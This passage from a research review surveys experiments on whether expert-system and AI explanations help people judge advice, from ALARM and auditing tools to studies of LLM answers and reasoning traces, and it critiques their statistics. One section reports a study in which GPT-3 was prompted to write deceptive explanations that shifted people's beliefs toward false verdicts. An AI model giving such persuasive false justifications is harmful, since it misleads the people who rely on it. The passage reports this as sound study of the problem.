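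This produced 65 judgments with explanations and 65 without. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program assessed whether the diagnoses were correct.

| After consulting ALARM, the participant | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added at least one wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Had a larger share of wrong diagnoses | 6 | 0 |
| Had a smaller share of wrong diagnoses | 13 | 16 |
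| Planned to act more confidently | 19 | 31 |
| Planned to act less confidently | 10 | 4 |
| Rated ALARM's model as too simple for the case | 14 | 24 |

Explanations helped mainly by keeping people from adding wrong diagnoses, and did less to get them to remove wrong ones they had already listed. Some people's lists got worse even though ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten cases. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that a surprising change in probability is more believable when the user can see what caused it.

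The result is less certain than Suermondt and Cooper's p-value suggests. They report 0.03 for the difference between seven judgments and one, which matches a one-tailed test, but a two-tailed test gives about 0.06. The calculation also treats the 130 judgments as independent, although only 13 people made them. They describe the work as a pilot study.

The effect on confidence depends on the measure. The figures in the table are based on the anaesthetist's judgment of how boldly each participant planned to act. A simpler measure recorded only the type of action, from continuing to monitor the patient to starting treatment. By that measure, confidence rose in 24 judgments with explanations and 20 without, a difference that was not significant.

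Participants may also have done better with INSITE partly because it gave them more to look at, so they thought about the case for longer. They used the computer until they felt they had done enough, and Suermondt and Cooper did not report how long each participant took.

Participants also criticised ALARM more often when they had explanations, though its model was the same either way. Suermondt and Cooper call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.10 is twice the usual limit. If the difference is real, explanations revealed the program's limits and also made people more confident in their own decisions. That combination would be good for catching mistakes, but ALARM made none in this study because the researchers had chosen cases it could diagnose. Anyone who moved towards its conclusions therefore became more accurate. The researchers left open whether explanations of misleading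 conclusions would expose the error or produce false confidence.

### A visible map of the rules

Nakatsu and Benbasat (2003), in *Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems*, varied both what an expert system explained and how it displayed its rules. They gave some people deep explanations of the principles behind its recommendations. They also showed some people a diagram of how the rules fitted together and others a flat display with the same information. Combining these choices produced four versions of the system, which let researchers measure the effect of each change and see whether the two work better together.

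A diagram of the rules could save users a good deal of work. A doctor using MYCIN had to type WHY twice to see how two rules were connected, but someone with a diagram could see it immediately. Nakatsu's thesis, *Enhancing the explanatory power of intelligent, model-based interfaces*, which includes the same experiment, argues that users who can explore a model of the system should understand better how it works, and so become better at solving problems with it.

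Participants with the appropriate support performed better on certain tasks and were more likely to adopt the correct strategy. Nakatsu and Benbasat reconstructed participants' strategies from computer logs of all their actions. The logs make the result more convincing because they are evidence that participants did better by using a better strategy.

Nakatsu and Benbasat's theory of "task-technology fit", which holds that a tool helps when it suits the task, predicts this improvement on only some tasks. However, testing several tasks also gives several chances to find a difference by accident. Another experiment supported the theory less. In *An experimental investigation of the effects of artificial intelligence systems*, Wongpinunwatana, Ferguson and Bowen (2000) gave 292 auditing students systems that either suited their task or did not. A rule-based system did not make students significantly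 more accurate on the structured tasks it suited, though a good fit did make students slightly more certain that their answers were correct.

### What students could do without the system

Accounting firms were particularly interested in learning because junior auditors traditionally developed their judgment by doing the work that expert systems were starting to help with. In *The Impact of an Expert System as a Decision Aid on Learning*, Eining (1987) tested whether practice with such a system would teach 191 accounting students at Oklahoma State University or make them dependent on it. Eining and Dorr later published what is evidently the same experiment, with the same design and number of students.

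The students read descriptions of a factory's payroll procedures and rated its internal controls, the checks that prevent mistakes and fraud, from 0 to 100. In the first of five weekly sessions, they rated five descriptions without help. Over the next three sessions, they practised on 24 more. Some had no aid, some had a questionnaire, some had an expert system without explanations, and some had an expert system with explanations. After each practice rating, every student saw an expert's rating of the same description. In the last session, they rated the original five again without help.

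| Aid during practice | Average error at the end | Change in error since the first session | Minutes per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Questionnaire | 23.8 | +0.9 | 2.3 |
| Expert system without explanations | 19.7 | −4.6 | 2.1 |
| Expert system with explanations | 19.7 | −3.2 | 2.2 |

The error is the average distance from the expert's rating. Students who had practised with an expert system ended about 4 points closer to the expert than those who had not, so they did learn something from it. The explanations apparently added nothing, since the expert-system groups with and without them differed by less than 0.1 points. With groups of this size, a difference of about 2.4 points would have been statistically significant, so access to explanations is unlikely to have helped nearly as much as the system itself.

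The explanation was a rule trace on a separate screen, which students could open by pressing a key, but the program did not record whether they did. Eining acknowledged that the rules might not have helped, or that the students might not have looked at them. Everett later found that rule traces help users reproduce a system's reasoning, while justifications help convince them that it is right. If so, a rule trace was suitable for teaching, which makes it more plausible that Eining's students did not open it.

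Even the best groups had not learned to judge as the expert did. The expert rated the five descriptions 70, 40, 65, 30 and 25, so a student who answered 50 every time would have had an average error of 18, lower than any group's. Students who had used the expert system improved compared with the other groups, but they agreed very little with one another about which controls were stronger.

Students were poor judges of their own progress. Every group tended to agree that the study had increased their knowledge of internal control, even those whose ratings had become no more accurate. Those groups may have learned something that the ratings didn't capture, but a researcher who relied on students' opinions would have missed the difference between an expert system and no aid.

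Steinbart and Accola also studied learning, and varied both the kind of explanation and how involved users were in the decision. In a published comment, Young objected that "involvement" meant evaluating the decision afterwards, which was just extra work. Young also objected that participants believed they were there to gain experience of using an expert system, so they had no reason to expect a test on its subject matter. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how much explanations can teach someone who is trying to learn. It also makes the experiment more like ordinary work, since an auditor with a deadline isn't preparing for a test either.

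### When explanations did teach

In their 2018 paper on deskilling, Arnold and colleagues tested whether people learn more from explanations they don't have to ask for. They studied 67 junior accountants who used an expert system on six simulated client cases during a three-day training course. Explanations appeared automatically for some of the accountants, while the others had to open them.

The researchers then assessed how each person organized the concepts of the field. A common way to do this is to ask people how closely pairs of concepts are related, map their answers, and compare the map with those of experts. Accountants who saw the explanations automatically had more expert-like maps. This suggests that Eining's students might have learned more if the rules had appeared on the main screen. But Arnold and colleagues' explanations also became more advanced as the accountants gained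 experience, so they may have been better explanations. Having an expert-like map is also not the same as making good decisions, though Arnold and colleagues cite research that links such maps to later performance.

More elaborate explanations don't always help people learn. Odom and Dorr compared six versions of an expert system for evaluating payroll controls. Users learned fewer facts as the explanations became more elaborate, especially when the explanations came at the end of the session. When they appeared throughout the session, some elaboration helped, but too much may have overloaded users. Neither elaboration nor timing affected how well users learned procedures.

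How much people learn also depends on what an explanation covers. Smedley and Sutton tested eight versions of a system with 294 students. They found strong evidence that explanations of facts help people acquire problem-solving knowledge, but explanations of procedures did not help in this way. This fits Anderson's theory of skill, in which people learn facts before procedures. A novice who does not yet know why the same clerk shouldn't both record hours and issue pay will learn little from a list of steps for checking whether one does.

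Other evidence shows that a system can improve decisions without teaching its users to make them. Arnold and colleagues describe an experiment by McCall and others in which novices did better than a comparison group while they had a computer system to help them, but significantly worse than that group once they lost it. In a study by Dowling and others, auditors from firms with more restrictive software did worse on a task without it than auditors from firms with less restrictive software. The software may not explain that difference, because firms that buy different software may also hire and train people differently. McCall's result is harder to dismiss, and it is the reverse of Eining's, so whether a system leaves its users more or less skilled must depend on how it works and how they use it.

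### How strong the evidence is

The table separates experiments in which researchers controlled the explanations from studies in which users chose how much to read. It also separates measures of decisions and learning from measures of opinion.

| Type of evidence | Main studies | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Causal evidence on decisions | Suermondt and Cooper, Nakatsu and Benbasat, and Mao's comparison of hypertext with conventional text | Explanations, or easier access to them, can improve decisions on some tasks |
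| Causal evidence on learning | Eining, Odom and Dorr, Smedley and Sutton, Arnold and colleagues | Explanations can teach, depending on their content, length and display, but merely offering a rule trace did not |
| Correlations | Gregor, and Dhaliwal's link between feedback explanations and accuracy | People who read more explanations sometimes do better, perhaps for other reasons |
| Changes in opinion only | Ye and Johnson, Wang and Benbasat | Explanations can change belief in a conclusion or trust in an adviser |

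The causal evidence that explanations improve decisions is encouraging but limited. Suermondt and Cooper had only 13 participants, and Nakatsu and Benbasat found gains on only some tasks. Mao's experiment tested better links rather than explanations as such, and probably counted agreement with the source experts as accuracy. The experiments on learning were mostly larger, but nearly all their participants were students or junior accountants, so they provide little evidence about whether an experienced professional would learn anything from an explanation.

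## Whether explanations helped users reject wrong advice

People who think of reasons why an event might happen tend to judge it more likely afterwards, which psychologists call the explanation effect. Someone who has just explained how a shop could go bankrupt within a year will usually think bankruptcy more likely than before, despite having learned nothing new about the shop. A likely cause is that reasons for bankruptcy now come to mind more easily than reasons against it.

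An expert system's explanation gives the reader such reasons, so it could have the same effect when the conclusion is wrong. Swinney's experiment on auditors and bad-loan reserves found this effect with negative explanations but not with positive ones. The result may not apply to other professions, since a lender who earns more by approving loans might be easier to reassure.

### Users as filters

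Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described the user of a typical expert system as gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad solutions. Woods noted that researchers knew very little about how well people could do this filtering.

Woods suggested using signal detection theory to measure whether explanations help users reject wrong advice. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the user can tell right solutions from wrong ones, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence the user needs before accepting a solution. An explanation that only lowers the criterion makes users accept more advice, both right and wrong. To help users catch errors, an explanation has to raise their sensitivity.

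Users are responsible for the outcome, but in practice they can only accept or reject the machine's solution, which makes it harder to filter out wrong advice. Some may find grounds to reject everything. Others may stop deciding for themselves, because they would be blamed heavily for overriding a machine that turned out to be right. Users can avoid both by solving the problem independently and comparing the answers, but this takes the work that the machine was supposed to save, as well as skill that they may lose if the machine normally does the task.

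Roth, Bennett and Woods studied technicians following a troubleshooting system (*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, 1987). Layton, Smith and McCoy studied airline pilots and included a case that the computer was bound to get wrong (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994).

### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Each of the 30 pilots used one of three versions of a flight-planning program to reroute an aircraft in flight. All three versions showed the same information: a map with the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead, and the time, fuel and distance for up to four routes. They differed in how much the computer proposed.

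In the third of four cases, scattered thunderstorms lay between Cheyenne and San Antonio. Because the computer treated the forecast as certain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge.

| Version | Who proposed routes | Pilots who chose the bad route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | The pilot drew them, and the computer worked out fuel and time | 1 of 10 |
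| On request | The computer found the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | The computer suggested one as soon as it detected a problem, and pilots could still ask for or draw others | 4 of 10 |

The results fall in the order one would expect if suggestions sway people, but the groups were tiny. A standard test comparing 1 of 10 pilots with 4 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.3, so this case alone is weak evidence.

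The researchers told pilots with the automatic version that the suggested route assumed no turbulence and no precipitation. This was a very short rule trace, and it was accurate given the forecast. It lacked what Toulmin calls a rebuttal, in this case "unless the forecast is wrong", but the screen showed everything a pilot needed to supply one.

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored alternatives to its suggestion, working out routes on both sides of the storms. That was more than in either other group. One of them drew a western route, rejected it because it met moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and chose the computer's route instead. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one. Layton and colleagues concluded that "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this behavior. The pilots had checked the alternative against a single criterion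 and had not checked the suggestion as carefully.

In the first of the four cases, an easier one, pilots who sketched a route had to choose each point along the way, so they zoomed in and saw how close the shortest route came to a storm. Six of these ten pilots chose a route that kept farther away. In each of the other two groups, nine of ten took the computer's route, which passed closer to the storm, often after looking only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable, but only the pilots who sketched tended to allow for an error in the forecast.

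Taking the suggestions away also led some pilots to choose a worse route. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south around a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer than the northern route. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 went north.

### Highlighted words and logic questions

Later advice often came from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of applying rules taken from experts. By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when this kind of advice came with an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, criticized this evidence because the program in those experiments was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the program therefore raised their scores, and they would have scored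 even higher by accepting all of its advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the program were about equally accurate. More than 1,600 people took part. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with help from the program saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the program. For the logic questions, it was a short argument. One of the researchers had written an argument for every wrong option in the same tone as those for the right ones, so that participants couldn't use style to tell them apart.

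On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the program was right 84% of the time. People who saw the program's answers and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to total accuracy on any of the three tasks.

Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the program was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. The invented case of 100 recommendations has the same pattern, but here the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the totals did not show them.

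The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy on the program's mistakes by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the program fail on obvious cases and learned to rely on it less, which would mean that their existing knowledge protected them from its wrong advice.

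The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the program's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the program less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because seeing evidence for the other answer can make people doubt good advice as well as bad.

Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the program's reasoning. In a sample of written comments, 17 participants, about 5% of those coded on their use of explanations, described doing so. Others used the highlights to read faster.

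### Making people think first

Designers can try to make people examine explanations when they don't do so on their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea of a cognitive forcing function from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's snap judgment.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement that was lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI recommended swaps and explained each one in terms of carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different one.

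Two ordinary versions showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of them also included a warning when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing versions, people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to get it. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove, and only on questions where the AI was wrong.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing versions |
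|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With ordinary explanations, people went from finding the right ingredient about half the time to almost never finding it. The forcing versions recovered slightly less than half of that loss. The explanations were unlikely to expose the error because they compared replacements and assumed the AI's list of ingredients was complete. People could better check the advice by looking at the picture for ingredients missing from the list.

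Overall accuracy was about the same with the forcing versions, where people found the right ingredient 57% of the time, as with ordinary explanations, where they found it 56% of the time. These totals imply that, when the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% with ordinary explanations to 67% with the forcing versions. People caught more of the AI's errors but lost about as many correct answers, so the forcing versions are worth using only where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

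Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing versions and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment cannot show that deciding first works better than a delay or a click. It also cannot show what the explanations did, because every version with an AI had them. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not significant.

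People found the forcing versions more complex. Those who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove. On the full task, when the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, but made no significant difference among those who do not (3% to 6%).

### When an answer is cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offered a simple account of these results. An explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets the user verify the answer. Whether it faithfully reports the program's reasoning is largely beside the point, because a person can understand how a program reached an answer and still not know whether the answer is right. (They accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a program.)

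Their example is a maze. Finding a way through can take a long search, but if the AI highlights a path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

Some invented figures show why this matters to a user who wants to save effort. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, solving a problem unaided takes 60 seconds, and accepting a wrong answer causes 200 seconds of work later. Following the path through a maze takes 10 seconds, and if it fails, the user then solves the maze unaided.

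| What the user does | Expected cost for a maze with a highlighted path | Expected cost for a review with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer unchecked | 0.2 × 200 = 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Solves the problem unaided | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Checks the explanation first | 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds | No quicker than solving it |

Checking the answer is the easiest option for the maze, while accepting it unchecked is easiest for the review. Overreliance can therefore be a sensible response to an explanation that saves no work, and telling people to be more careful would not change the effort involved.

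*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports a maze experiment, found that explanations can reduce overreliance without any forcing function. It explains the results by how much effort it takes to do the task and to check the explanation. In Bansal's study, highlighted words gave participants no advantage over a confidence score. One book review opened with praise and ended with criticism. The AI called it positive and highlighted a sentence that was in fact enthusiastic. To discover the mistake, a reader had to read to the end, as they would have without the AI's help.

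Even for a maze, a path can confirm only one of the two possible answers, that there is a way through. A broken path doesn't rule out a working one, and an AI that answers "no way through" has no path for the user to check.

Fok and Weld also classified 29 decision tasks from earlier studies, looking for cases in which a person and an AI did better together than either did alone and needed explanations to do so.

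| Did the explanation let users verify the answer? | Tasks | Person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | All 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, and in those the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation |

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of the classifications look debatable. For example, they class a written rationale for an answer about a long document as unverifiable in one study, but an interactive rationale in a similar task as verifiable in another. A stronger test of the theory would be to rate how verifiable the explanations are before running the experiments.

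### Answers from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affected 308 people who answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers generated Theta's responses by asking ChatGPT to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, so the explanations were post-hoc justifications of an answer already chosen. Some responses also included three links to real and mostly accurate sources.

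| What Theta gave with its answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy on right and wrong answers, which were equally common. When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

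Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose more for right answers, so accuracy went up slightly, but acceptance of wrong answers had started higher and had less room to rise. Sources were the only addition that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In Woods's terms, sources improved sensitivity (how well people told right answers from wrong ones), while explanations mostly lowered the criterion (how convinced people had to be before accepting an answer). Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

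Without sources, people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same, at an average of 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. An explanation also made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a right answer (28%, down from 71%), and the drop for wrong answers was nearly as large.

Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link to a source, just as most users of expert systems did not use the explanation facilities. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The links may not account for the whole difference, because people chose whether to click. Sources would presumably have helped more if more people had opened them, though even those who clicked usually ended up with the wrong answer.

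Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the answer to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was yes, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, though they came from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

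The remaining 69.7% is a problem for a simple version of Fok and Weld's theory. Checking the Brazil answer required one rough division of numbers given in the text. Readers may not check an explanation, even when checking is easy, if nothing prompts them to do the calculation.

### Explanations written to mislead

Kim's participants did not state their beliefs before reading explanations for wrong answers, so nobody could measure how much each person's belief had changed. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate how true statements were from 1 to 5, showed them an AI's verdict, and let them revise their ratings. Some people saw only the label "true" or "false". Others also saw a reason, which the researchers got by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete "This is false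 because" or "This is true because".

For news headlines, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the total shift therefore came from the label, and about 30% came from the explanation.

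Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may reflect the rating scale rather than how convincing the lies were. If people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, deceptive explanations could shift them further. On a scale of 1 to 5, someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but down by 3 after a deceptive one. The comparison with bare labels avoids this problem because both groups received the same wrong verdicts.

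Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive. Suppose the AI labels a headline about a city banning cars as false. "Many people there drive to work" doesn't support that verdict, since a city can ban cars that people use. "The city has no power to ban cars" would support it if it were true. A careful reader can reject the first explanation from the text alone, but needs to know something about the city's powers to reject the second. Training in logic would therefore help only with the first kind.

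People's scores on a test of reflective thinking, which measures how well they resist tempting wrong answers, made no significant difference to how much the deceptive feedback swayed them. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the experiment, adds that people who were confident in their own knowledge were in some cases more influenced by the misleading reasons.

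The researchers ranked GPT-3's output and kept the best examples, so its typical explanation would probably have persuaded fewer people. Newer models write better explanations without such selection. The result is therefore more likely to understate the problem today than to exaggerate it.

### What the successful cases had in common

Overreliance fell when people could compare the advice with something that did not depend on it. In the maze experiment they could compare it with the maze, and in Kim's with a source that someone else had written. Participants who had to choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion could compare it with their own answer, and the book reviewers could easily form their own reading of the text. The contradictory explanations are a partial exception, because people compared one part of the advice with another.

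The comparison also had to be easy enough. The pilots had the weather map in front of them, but to judge a route against it, they had to think about how several storms might move. Sketching drew their attention to that evidence one leg at a time.

Most expert-system explanations gave users little that helped them spot wrong advice. When MYCIN answered HOW with the number of an earlier question, a doctor could check the answer typed in for that question against the patient's chart. This could reveal a mistake in the data but not a mistake in a rule, because a rule trace doesn't give the reasons for a rule.

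## What people do with the reasoning traces of language models

A reasoning trace gives its reader much more to check than a rule trace did. When a doctor typed HOW, MYCIN listed rules without the reasons for them, while a language model's trace may contain a whole calculation, revisions and a comparison of possible answers. But MYCIN built its reply from a record of the rules it had used, whereas a reasoning trace is more text from the same model and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups showed people traces and measured whether they judged answers better, found mistakes, or understood what the model had done.

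### What users see

Chatbots differ in how much of the trace they show. DeepSeek lets users read the full trace of its R1 model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead. A third option is to show a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after its answer to justify it.

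In one problem from their experiment, R1 had to evaluate an integral from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The full trace contains a shortcut based on symmetry, a second derivation of that shortcut as a check, the integration line by line, and several sentences about how to format the answer. The summary, which another model wrote, keeps the shortcut but replaces the integration with the words "After performing the necessary calculations", so someone who reads only the summary cannot check the integration for mistakes. The post-hoc explanation is a tidy derivation that includes the calculation, but a third model wrote it from only the problem and R1's answer.

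None of the experiments described here can show how often people open or read a trace in everyday use, because all of them put the text directly on the screen. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked a link to a source, so many traces behind a click may go unread too. If they do, traces affect ordinary users less than they affect participants in experiments. Logs from a widely used chatbot would show how often users open them.

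People may also respond to seeing a chatbot "think", whatever the text says about the problem. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Before the advice appeared, one group saw a sentence or two about giving emotional support for five seconds. A second group saw a statement about relying on expert knowledge, and a third saw no thinking text.

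People who saw the statement about expertise rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from those who saw no statement. The emotional statement raised empathy ratings from 45.8 to 55.6. Neither statement significantly changed how competent people thought the chatbot was.

The advice in all three groups came from the same instructions, so the extra trust probably did not reflect better advice. The researchers had a model write the statements for display and told it what to emphasise, so the statements were not reasoning traces in the strict sense. The wait may explain part of the effect. Some people took it as a sign of care, and one said the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". Others found it irritating.

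### Accepting and rejecting answers

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people who cannot easily check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, who had studied some science but would struggle with the entrance exam. Each participant judged R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants received $3, plus $0.25 for every answer they judged correctly.

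The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25, although the published percentages for two of the groups fit 24 people better. One group saw only the answer. Each other group also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments on both sides.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | False trust |
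|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. The table somewhat supports this for post-hoc explanations, but not for traces. With a trace, people accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. If the difference is real, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though only by making them reject fewer right answers.

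The last column needs care. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / (right answers accepted + wrong answers accepted)

Right and wrong answers were equally common, so the percentages can go directly into the formula. False trust was 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0) = 41.9% with a trace and 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3% with the answer alone. People caught no more mistakes with a trace, but they accepted more right answers, which enlarged the denominator and lowered false trust by about 5 points.

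False trust was highest when people had no explanation. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. The discussion also says that only arguments on both sides reduced false trust below the no-explanation level, but all four kinds of explanation did.

The measure also depends on how often the model is right. If R1 had answered 90% of the problems correctly and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been about 7% with a trace and 9% without one, even though people would have been no better at spotting a mistake. A low figure can simply reflect a more accurate model, so it is safer to look at the acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

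### How certain the results are

With about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones in each group, chance could have moved these percentages a good deal. A simple calculation gives a 95% interval for the effect of traces compared with the answer alone:

| Measure | Observed change with a trace | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | +15 points | +2 to +28 |
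| Wrong answers accepted | 0 points | −14 to +14 |
| Answers judged correctly | +7 points | −2 to +17 |

These intervals treat every judgment as independent, but each person made eight, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The results are compatible with traces helping people considerably, and also with traces making people accept many more wrong answers. The experiment therefore establishes neither that traces are harmless nor that they persuade people regardless of correctness.

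In the appendix, Palod and colleagues used significance tests to compare every other group with the one that saw arguments on both sides. People who saw traces did not differ significantly from that group in accuracy, in accepting right answers or in accepting wrong ones. None of these tests compared people who saw traces with people who saw no explanation.

Two other differences in judgment were statistically significant. People who saw only the answer judged less accurately than those who saw arguments on both sides (p = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided post-hoc explanation accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). But the appendix reports simpler comparisons of the same groups, and in both cases the 95% interval is consistent with no difference. With twelve comparisons of judgment, one false positive would not be surprising.

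### Arguments on both sides

The two-sided explanation still has the most promising results in the table. People who saw it accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. They also accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group.

It is not obvious why arguments against an answer would help. R1 answered the integral problem correctly, so the model that wrote the arguments had no real mistake to point out. It listed possible mistakes instead, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one part of the calculation. Most participants probably couldn't do the calculation needed to rule this out. The arguments may be more specific when the answer is wrong, or people may have read more carefully when they had two sides to weigh.

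When Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for both answers, accuracy did not improve significantly, so Palod and colleagues' result would need repeating in a larger experiment before a designer relied on it.

### What people knew about the problem

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. When they said they could not solve it, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 58.9% with a trace. When they said they knew the solution, they judged 80.0% correctly with the answer alone but 63.6% with a trace.

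Few people said they knew the solution, so that drop could easily be chance. But a long and confident derivation could plausibly have led some of them to abandon a right answer. The gain among people who couldn't solve the problem is harder to explain, because they couldn't verify the answer, and Fok and Weld considered verification essential.

Perhaps they noticed signs of trouble without following the mathematics. After each judgment, participants indicated whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached the answer. From the published percentages, it is possible to work out how people judged R1's answers when they found a trace helpful and when they did not:

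| Was the trace helpful? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 | 8 of 51 |
| No | 20 of 38 | 38 of 49 |

R1 was wrong in 56% of the cases where people called the trace unhelpful and 45% of the cases where they called it helpful, so an unhelpful trace was a weak sign that the answer was wrong. People reacted to unhelpful traces far more strongly than this difference justified, rejecting nearly half of the right answers that came with them. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer and caught only 8 of 51 mistakes.

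The causation may also run in the other direction. Participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so someone who had already decided that R1 was wrong had little reason to call its trace helpful.

### Texts that people find helpful

People found 56.5% of the full traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 64.0% of summaries, 72.4% of arguments on both sides and 83.0% of one-sided post-hoc explanations. This order is odd because the trace was the only one of the four that R1 wrote while reaching its answer. The model that wrote the post-hoc explanations never saw the trace, so it had no information about how R1 reached the answer and could only show how someone might.

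Readers presumably assumed that a clear route to the answer was the route R1 had taken. Similarly, the auditors in Ye and Johnson's study found justifications more convincing than rule traces, though a justification need not describe anything the program did.

Full traces are also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated texts about which events in a short passage happened at the same time. Each person saw one kind of text for five questions and rated it from 1 to 5.

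| Rating | R1's full trace | Summary of the trace | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 |
| The reasoning fits the facts in the passage | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 |
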